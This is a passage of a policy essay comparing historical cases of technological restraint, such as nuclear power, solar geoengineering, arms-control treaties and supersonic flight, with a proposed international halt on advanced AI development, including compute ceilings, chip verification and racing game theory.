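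Regulation also explains only part of the rise in costs. A 2020 study of American reactors by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision was meant to satisfy regulators, but the study also found very low productivity on building sites. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to build 31 reactors, but they completed only two. Those two, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Wikipedia's *Nuclear renaissance in the United States* lists cheap gas, weak demand for electricity, lack of finance and fears after Fukushima as causes of so few being built.

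### The nuclear revival

American policy has since turned in favour of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that the commission would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In 2026 the commission proposed simpler environmental reviews, which its officials called the most significant change in decades, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations*.

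The commission then issued a construction permit for a TerraPower reactor in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and one for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, in September. Zaremba (2026) notes in *Small Modular Reactors Finally Have Real Momentum in the U.S* that the authority had not set a date to start construction. In POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026), the president of the American Nuclear Society writes that five reactor designs had achieved a sustained chain reaction since June. Young (2026) reports in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs remain high. It will take years to learn whether the new designs are cheap to build.

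The government is also lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen three closed plants. They shut largely because their electricity was too expensive, according to McDermott's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). But two now have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra to power their data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the revival almost exclusively serves AI, and that the government is using a supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards.

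European countries are divided over nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to allow nuclear power again. Nine countries in eastern Europe plan up to 18 reactors at a cost of at least €185 billion, according to nuclear-news' *A $200 Billion Nuclear Boom Is Counting On America* (2026). Germany has not reopened its plants. Outside Europe, Taiwan closed its last plant the same week as the Belgian vote. The restraint on nuclear power has lasted about forty years in some countries, but in the United States it weakened quickly once the government and rich customers wanted more reactors.

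### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most widely discussed method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes cool the planet in the same way, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so.

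The geoengineering study in the AI Impacts series, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that geoengineering would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits worth roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century. No country has tried it. For many years scientists hardly wrote about it, partly because they feared that governments would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research. Researchers had published one or two papers on geoengineering a year before then, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50.

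Outdoor experiments have been harder to start. In 2011 British researchers planned to spray about 150 litres of water from a hose held up by a balloon, to test the equipment. They postponed the test after campaigners objected, and cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over patents. A Harvard team later hoped to release a kilogram or two of chalk-like dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it planned a first flight over northern Sweden that would have released nothing, but several environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, protested. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

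Heninger argues that opponents have blocked geoengineering at an early stage, because large countries will not use it without experiments to measure its effects. Opponents of the experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which is somewhat circular, since showing this would require experiments. But the estimate of an enormous benefit assumes that geoengineering is much less risky than climate change. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, ask whether it could be riskier. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the flights after several decades, most of the warming they had masked would return within a few years, much faster than societies and ecosystems could adapt. A government that held back for this reason would be exercising ordinary caution and would not necessarily be giving up trillions of dollars.

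Opposition to geoengineering has weakened. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present it as a possible emergency remedy. In 2025 a British government agency set aside about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban after the company launched balloons there. Stardust, a better-funded American-Israeli company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, which it hopes to sell to governments.

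None of this has noticeably changed the climate, but Make Sunsets has released material into the air, which the Harvard team never managed to do. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) warn of "poorly planned, unmanaged, uncoordinated injections" with no rules to govern them. Some American states have responded with bans, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025. The scientific taboo had much less effect on entrepreneurs than on people who needed grants and the respect of colleagues, as embryo editing has also shown.

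### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, so they can learn within weeks whether a vaccine works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tens of thousands of people offered to take part. But British researchers did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021, after several countries had approved vaccines, and their study did not test a vaccine. Of the 36 healthy young adults in the study, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill.

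Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have made vaccines available one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life, which works out to 720,000 years for each month gained. If a typical person who died of Covid lost about ten years of life, that is 72,000 deaths prevented per month gained, which roughly fits the AI Impacts range if vaccines had arrived at least two months sooner.

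It is far from certain that human challenge trials would have sped up Covid vaccination. The opposing article in Genetic Literacy Project's *Human challenge trials* (2020) pointed out that the world was recording almost 100,000 new cases a day, enough for any ordinary trial. This was largely right, as Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials in late July 2020 and had clear results by mid-November. Researchers would also have needed time to prepare a safe dose of virus, and testing a vaccine in healthy young people provides little evidence of how well it protects the old. Factory capacity limited supply for months after approval, so an earlier licence would not have brought vaccinations forward by the same amount of time.

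Challenge trials are also more common than the AI Impacts study implies. It counted at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, but a 2023 review by Jupiter Adams-Phipps and colleagues found 308 since 1980, with about 15,000 participants and no deaths. Ethics boards have approved the trials most readily for diseases that doctors can treat, such as malaria and cholera, but boards can also change their minds. Shufro (2023), in *How human challenge trials accelerate vaccine development*, describes how Anna Durbin, an American vaccine researcher, saw the Zika virus spread in Brazil, where 3,500 babies were born with abnormally small heads in four months. In 2017 an ethics panel advised against infecting volunteers with Zika, partly because they might pass it to others. Durbin's team later won approval and infected volunteers under stricter conditions.

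This is the weakest of the three AI Impacts examples of a resisted temptation. Ethics boards delayed some useful trials, but the largest sums in the estimate depend on trials that might not have saved much time.

### Modified crops and supersonic airliners

AI Impacts lists genetically modified crops as a plausible case that it has not investigated. American farmers began growing them widely in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The beef scandal left many Europeans unwilling to believe official assurances about food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. The European Union approved no new modified crops for about six years from 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

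The ruling changed little on European farms. A 2015 law let each member state ban modified crops on its territory, and 17 states and parts of two others did so. Farmers in the EU grow only one type, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Elsewhere the crops spread to about 200 million hectares. A 2014 analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, with the largest gains in poorer countries.

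Yet the EU still imports the kind of genetically modified crops that Europeans refuse to grow. It buys around 30 million tonnes of soya a year to feed its animals, and most of that is genetically modified. A country could similarly ban the training of advanced AI models at home while its companies paid to use foreign ones. Such a ban might satisfy voters, but it would not stop other countries from developing superintelligence.

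The EU is now relaxing its rules for gene-edited crops. In 2018 its highest court decided that gene-edited plants came under the same law as older genetically modified crops, even when breeders had added no foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to treat many edited plants much like conventional ones. The deal keeps the strict rules for crops edited to tolerate weedkillers and for those that contain genes from unrelated species.

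Supersonic airliners met resistance even earlier. In the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to develop one that would carry more than 250 passengers at almost three times the speed of sound, and 26 airlines reserved 122 of them. An aircraft flying that fast creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang. In 1964 officials tested whether the public would tolerate these sonic booms by making 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. Opponents also objected to the cost to taxpayers and warned that exhaust gases might damage the ozone layer. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, by 51 votes to 46 in the Senate, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

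Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 carried paying passengers, and the last retired in 2003. The ban on supersonic flight over land removed many of the best routes. Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and most airlines cancelled their options in 1973, the year oil prices began to rise sharply. Supersonic travel probably would not have been profitable on a large scale even without the ban.

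In June 2025 President Trump told the aviation authority to replace the ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit. A few months earlier Boom Supersonic, an American company, had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, by flying at a height and speed at which the air bends the shock wave upwards. Boom hopes to carry passengers around the end of the decade. No airline currently offers supersonic flights, more than fifty years after Congress cancelled Boeing's aircraft.

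### How caution became lasting restraint

Several of these technologies faced rules that were easy to tighten and hard to relax. American reactor operators must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", taking cost into account. Critics of the rule argue that whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, further precautions start to look reasonable and use up the savings. The events of 2024 to 2026 show that politicians can reverse this process, but it took decades and a sharp rise in demand for electricity.

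Regulators also have lopsided incentives. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023), AI Impacts' summary of its cases, makes the point that officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, after a small trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. The parents of those children could complain to the regulator, but nobody could identify the people a vaccine might have saved.

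Memorable incidents strengthened the opposition for decades. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated until 1972, although the doctors did not infect them. Public anger about the study led to the 1974 law that established ethics boards. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events cause opposition or merely give existing opponents a good argument. Italy's 2011 vote against nuclear power suggests that they can cause it, since only three years earlier Italians had elected a government that promised new reactors. But it is hard to predict how an accident will affect policy. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors, while Britain kept its plans to build more.

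Local protests can also grow into national campaigns. In the early 1960s residents stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar local protests later led to national organisations. Something comparable may be happening with AI. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data centre construction. Leicht opposes the bill, but accepts that it would amount to a pause in AI development.

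Finally, a technology that few people build has little chance to improve. With many products, each doubling of the total number made cuts the cost by a roughly constant share:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

If each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20%, then after ten doublings a unit costs about a tenth as much as the first. Solar panels have followed a curve like this. Korzekwa argues that nuclear power did too until about 1970, when regulation and protest slowed construction and so stopped engineers from learning to build more cheaply. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American plants of a given design usually cost more than the first one, so the American record only partly fits this argument. South Korea kept building similar reactors and now builds them for about a quarter of the American cost.

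A halt would probably slow AI in the same way, by depriving developers of customers, income and experience. But AI companies have already been through many of those doublings, and a halt could not erase what their engineers have learned.

### Would a lasting pause need a police state?

In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), Heninger thinks AI could stall as undramatically as nuclear power did in the United States. Regulators made new plants too expensive, and the rest of society carried on. Someone in 1978 who learned that the country would complete no newly started nuclear plant until 2023 might instead have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government.

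The argument depends on Heninger's claim that a few cities produce most of the advances in any industry, and that a group of innovators broken up by regulation does not usually re-form in another country. Developing new technology requires investors, skilled people and the rule of law, which countries that flout international norms tend to lack. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so it should be easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread.

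Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same online debate, expected the opposite. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose predicted that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a pause, or work for them remotely, and that those countries would try to take the lead. Chips would also keep improving, so developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. If chip performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. Belrose considered a worldwide pause very unlikely, and feared that the global government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

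Matthew Barnett, another participant, wrote explicitly of a global police state. Barnett argued that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP to train, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. That much compute cost only about $1 million in 2023. Barnett calculated that even if a ban raised chip prices by 1,000%, a decade of continued progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and researchers can develop them with small experiments. To stop this work, governments would have to suppress what most people regard as free speech.

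Barnett's and Heninger's positions are closer than they sound. Barnett gave a chance of between 10% and 50% that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, and named American nuclear regulation as one model for doing so. Heninger concedes that most of the historical evidence covers pauses of about fifty years and is of little use for judging a pause of a thousand. They mainly disagree about whether progress would continue during a ban. Heninger expects it to slow dramatically as money and talent leave the field, while Barnett's calculation assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving at about their usual pace.

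MIRI's plan also caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and it restricts research as well to address Barnett's problem. It avoids a police state only if governments can enforce the research ban by ordinary means, such as licences, audits and the threat of prosecution. Nuclear power offers limited reassurance that they can, because nobody can build a power station secretly or at home.

Belrose also has better historical evidence than Heninger allows that restricted technologies move to other countries. Genetically modified crops were widely grown in the Americas while Europe refused to grow them. According to the International Energy Agency, 48 of the 52 reactors on which construction started between 2017 and 2024 were of Chinese or Russian design. Zaremba notes that the few small modular reactors in operation are all in those two countries. After the United States stopped building reactors, the industry's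 centre moved to its rivals, though this took decades.

Heninger is right that ordinary laws and institutions can hold back an industry for a very long time without a dictatorship. But most of these laws applied within one country or region, and their supporters did not need other countries to stop too. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors achieved what German voters wanted even though France kept its own. An American law against superintelligence would still leave Americans exposed to a system built in China. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar distinction and expresses more optimism about domestic regulation than about international restraint.

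### Who would have earned the money

AI Impacts' main doubt about its study is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Korzekwa writes that the total value at stake was enormous, but that it is unclear whether any company or government could have captured $10 billion of it or $1 trillion. Most of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people who avoided lung disease, and they do not pay power companies for clean air. Pfizer would have sold about as many vaccines if it had started two months earlier. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but AI Impacts estimates the net benefit to a single large country at about $10 billion a year, and an oil company might barely cover its costs.

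Genetically modified crops in Europe and supersonic passenger flight also fit this pattern. Seed companies could have earned more in Europe, but shoppers there saw no benefit from modified maize and farmers already had good alternatives. Supersonic flight would have saved a few hours for passengers who could afford it, but everyone under the flight path would have heard the boom. In both cases, the people who stood to benefit were few or would have gained only modestly, and a much larger group had reason to object.

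AI offers far larger private rewards. Korzekwa compared the sums in the study with AI funding of about $100 billion a year, a 2023 figure that is now badly out of date. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, but the total is more than forty times the $16 billion a year that Heninger thinks the United States lost by making nuclear power too expensive.

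Investors' spending on AI may not turn out to be profitable, in which case the temptation to develop it will shrink. But a government seeking a halt now would have to overcome their expectation that it will be. The companies that would lose from a halt already exist, know how much they would lose and can afford to lobby against it. Nuclear power shows how much the backing of such companies can matter. For decades the benefits of American reactors were spread too thinly for anyone to fight hard for them, and restraint began to weaken when technology companies offered to pay extra for the electricity, which they wanted largely for AI.

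## Which features of these cases carry over to AI

AI differs from the technologies people have held back in its commercial value and in other ways. The table below compares the main cases on the features that matter most for a halt.

| Case | Value given up | Substitute | Who had to comply | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Harm from one breach | How far it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
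| Battleships, 1922 | High | Cruisers, carriers | Five navies | Yes for numbers, not for weight | Small | Almost 15 years |
| Atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1946–50 | Very high | None | The US and the Soviet Union | Tests yes, factories hardly | Large | Never agreed |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Moderate | Underground tests | Three states at first | Yes | Small | Still holds |
| New nuclear states, 1968 | High for a few | An ally's protection | About 190 states | Often, with inspectors | Serious, but others could deter the new owner | One member left and built a bomb |
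| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | Nuclear weapons | All members | Hardly | Possibly very large | The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low by then | Other weapons | All members | Yes for declared stocks | Limited | Mostly; Syria and Russia broke it |
| CFCs, 1987 | Modest | Nearly ready | Every country | Yes, after years | Small | Almost completely |
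| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Little | Mirror molecules | A few laboratories | Hardly | Possibly catastrophic | So far |
| Gene-edited babies | Little | Embryo testing | Clinics everywhere | Hardly | Small for everyone else | One known breach |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Moderate | Coal, gas | One country at a time | Yes | None for the neighbours | Decades, now weakening |
| AI halt | Very high | Narrow AI, in part | Every state with many chips | Large data centres yes, research hardly | Extinction, if MIRI is right | Untried |

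No case resembles AI on every feature. The atomic bomb comes closest in value, and the attempt to stop it at the start failed. Mirror bacteria come closest in the harm one breach might do, but hardly anyone loses by not making them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and ranks AI worst on all eight. It overstates the difficulty of verification, classing AI as unobservable because it is software. That software runs on chips, and the largest clusters of chips are easy to see.

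Hatz points out that comparing two technologies can be useful even where they differ, since it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But advocates and critics of a halt also want to learn from history how likely a halt is to hold.

### Technologies that people forgot

Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that restraint was more common than it looks. The weapons that states gave up are much less well known than the ones they built, and some left no public record. People who do come across an abandoned project tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas's list of such projects includes a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller planned (about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima), radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network.

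The argument is sound, but several of the examples are weaker than they look. Project West Ford was an American plan to put about half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and they worked, but it dropped the idea, mainly because communications satellites were better. Maas also credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but American aircraft stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the relevant treaty. Nuclear-powered bombers lost much of their purpose once long-range missiles arrived.

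AI itself is one of the past cases. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. This took no restraint, because the programme had not produced machines that could think. Funding returned once AI began to work.

Maas concedes that the motives for past restraint were mixed and that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier. A single institution often controlled the abandoned technology, so one decision could end it, whereas many companies and governments are developing AI. Public aversion also helped in the past. In 2022, Maas thought the public was less averse to AI, though that aversion has probably grown since.

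Like the AI Impacts cases, Maas's list shows that restraint happens but not how often. Working out a rate would require a list of every technology that states or companies seriously wanted and could have built, including those they did build. The record of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest, and about half of the serious programmes succeeded.

### What is an uncontrolled machine worth?

Critics of a halt say that no banned technology had expected benefits as large as those of superintelligence. Advocates of a halt reply that builders would not get these benefits, because a machine that nobody controls is worth nothing to them.

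The disagreement matters because it changes the kind of game rival countries are playing. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, calls the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected than if both did. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, disputes that description in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

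Carlsmith imagines that your country and a rival can each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that you lead. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between one you lead and one the rival leads. Rushing is the better choice if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, it adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world may not be worth that.

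This is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to chase a hare. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, because each hunter does best by doing what he expects the others to do.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the numbers. Let a world you lead be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world your rival leads v, and suppose that mutual restraint produces something halfway between your order and your rival's. If the rival holds back:

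value of rushing = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

value of holding back = 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2

Holding back is better whenever v is above about 0.11, so rushing makes sense only if you think a world led by your rival would be almost as bad as extinction.

But the result depends heavily on the 50%. Suppose a president thinks a world led by China would be half as good as one led by the United States, so that v is 0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.675, and the president should hold back only if rushing carries a risk of extinction above about 33%. A president who put that risk at 10%, the figure that MIRI attributes to many experts, would rush even if restraint removed the danger completely, because rushing would be worth 0.9 and holding back 0.75. So the reply that an uncontrolled machine is worthless works on leaders who think loss of control is likely, but much less well on those who think it merely possible.

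Carlsmith grants that the players may have false beliefs. A government that sees no danger will rush whatever the others do, and would not want an agreement in which everyone slowed down. That is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players at least want such an agreement.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. According to Mahmood, American AI companies lead their Chinese rivals by six to twelve months, and some policymakers in Washington want to extend the lead by up to two years before negotiating. They believe this would push Beijing to settle, but it could equally convince Beijing that Washington means to win, which is a reason to rush in Carlsmith's game.

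Another gap in the advocates' reply is that it covers only superintelligence, while a halt would also forbid the models that come before it, which developers may well be able to control and can certainly sell. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail, because soldiers and civilians use nearly the same systems and will come to depend on them. It argues that arms control for superintelligence has better prospects, because nobody depends on superintelligence yet and inspectors could probably tell its development apart from most civilian work. MIRI's ceiling is not limited to superintelligence, since it would forbid developers to train models that companies already sell.

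### How many failures could a halt survive?

Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. That is four states in 56 years, or one every fourteen years. If breaches of an AI halt came at the same average rate, and at random:

chance of no breach in 20 years = e^(−20 × 4/56) ≈ 24%

If breaches of a halt were as frequent as new nuclear states have been, the chance of getting through five years without one would be about 70%. For a 90% chance of getting through twenty years, breaches would have to be almost fourteen times rarer.

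The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that one state's success does not affect another's, and that each new nuclear state corresponds to one new superintelligence. None of these assumptions is quite true. The rate is also based on only four cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the twenty-year figure is wide, from about 3% to 68%. The last time a new state tested a bomb was in 2006, so the world has just gone twenty years without another.

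The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. If only members that left the treaty and built a weapon count, North Korea is the only case, and the chance of going twenty years without one rises to 70%. MIRI's plan would not let countries stay outside the treaty as India did, but that rule would be hard to enforce.

A halt to AI could work less well than controls on nuclear weapons because better algorithms keep making AI easier to build. Carlsmith uses an estimate that they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If the leaders paused, a rogue project with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, the project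 with a tenth of the compute would catch up in less than seven months. These figures all assume that research continues at its usual pace, which MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent.

One reason for optimism about a halt is that a secret AI project would have to do something nobody has done, whereas the four nuclear states were copying an existing weapon.

A breach of an AI halt would be harder to undo, however. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could check its uranium. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that nobody could verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

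Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of policing research may make a pause lasting decades unworkable, but that a large group of countries controlling compute could be reasonably confident of maintaining one for at least a few years. The nuclear figures weakly support the same conclusion.

### Reactors, data centres and software

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, but "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". Amir adds that the inputs to AI are spread across the world economy.

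This is true of data and skilled people but much less so of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three companies make the fast memory they need. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed controlling uranium from the mine.

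Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

What an outsider could see depends on the size of the cluster. The descriptions in the table below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are based on each chip running at half its peak speed, which MIRI also assumes in its estimates.

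| H100 chips or equivalent | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, 10 MW of power | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred chips, too few to find from the air, could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in four months. Miotti and Aguirre both propose a ceiling of 10^27, which the same chips would need more than 300 years to reach. The looser ceiling is far easier to enforce, but it would let developers use a thousand times as much compute, and better algorithms would make that compute more dangerous every year.

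A government that deliberately hid its chips could be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could supply that much power, so the site would not need to connect to the public grid.

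Training is the only stage that needs so much hardware. According to Peter Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a handful. If inspectors missed the training run, they would have to find those few chips, which take up much less space than any weapons factory.

Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have made about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find all the clusters of that size, and thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people could advance the field, few enough for inspectors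 to interview. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its present level. Such a cut would delay progress a great deal, but little evidence supports his guess, and the penalties would not deter AI systems that did the research themselves.

States may also refuse inspections that would work. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. The Soviet Union feared this about the Baruch Plan, and AI inspections would raise the same problem because inspectors would learn where a country keeps its chips, and an enemy would want to bomb those sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts similar problems, and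 adds that states will accept less intrusive inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider the danger from AI less urgent.

### Banning something before it exists

LeCun has compared rules for superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. Engineers first ran a jet engine in 1937, and nobody in 1920 could have said what such a ban should cover or which safety rules would help. The comparison has some merit, because MIRI cannot describe the design of a superintelligence. Its proposal limits compute instead, which would also restrict many harmless systems.

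States have banned weapons in advance, though. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The prospect was already near, since the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb in space in 1962 and damaged several satellites. The treaty has no inspectors for orbit, yet no country is known to have put such a weapon there. The Soviet Union came close. From 1969 it had a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth, but the American government decided that less than a full orbit did not breach the treaty.

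Neither superpower gave up much by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to maintain. The ban may now be under strain. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not used these weapons in battle, but prototypes existed. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the Pentagon cancelled an American one as the talks ended. Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror. By that test, this was an easy case, because soldiers had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy and the idea of thousands of blinded veterans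 was repellent.

Both bans also prohibited a narrow use of a technology rather than the technology itself. Armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not forbid accidental blinding. A halt, by contrast, would stop work on general AI itself.

Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human decision, show that binding rules are hard to agree on when the military value is high. Governments have been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the same convention that produced the laser ban. At the latest talks, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 members work by consensus, so they agreed only to develop possible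 rules by 2028 and left open whether these would be binding.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Activists say that in a few places armies have already used drones that choose their own targets.

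Timing explains part of the failure, since weapons become harder to ban once armies rely on them. Advocates of a halt can cite this against LeCun's advice to wait. But the United States and Russia were already resisting a ban in the 2010s, when hardly any such weapons existed, because they expected to want them. A government that expects to want superintelligence could object just as early.

### Fear after the Cuban missile crisis

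Some advocates expect political will to appear after a serious accident. Lewis gives the best historical support for this, though he doubts that an AI agreement is near. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a generation of agreements because leaders in Washington and Moscow remembered the Second World War and shared a fear of a nuclear one.

The dates fit, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963, and the test ban and the treaties on outer space and nonproliferation all came within six years of the Cuban missile crisis. Mahmood claims that strategic arms deals succeed only between equals, or when one side has accepted that it cannot win. The test ban is a partial exception, because the United States still had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963.

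Fear also drove the arms race. Soviet leaders concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they must never again be so far behind, and their stock of warheads more than tripled by 1970. Hiroshima had frightened people too, but in 1946 only one side had the bomb. By 1962 each side had reason to fear the other's weapons, and each could make itself safer by agreeing to rules.

Governments may need to act on AI before a disaster shows them its dangers. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that future technologies may cause no harm comparable to Hiroshima before governments need to act. The ozone hole alarmed governments before many people had suffered, but CFCs were much easier to give up than AI would be.

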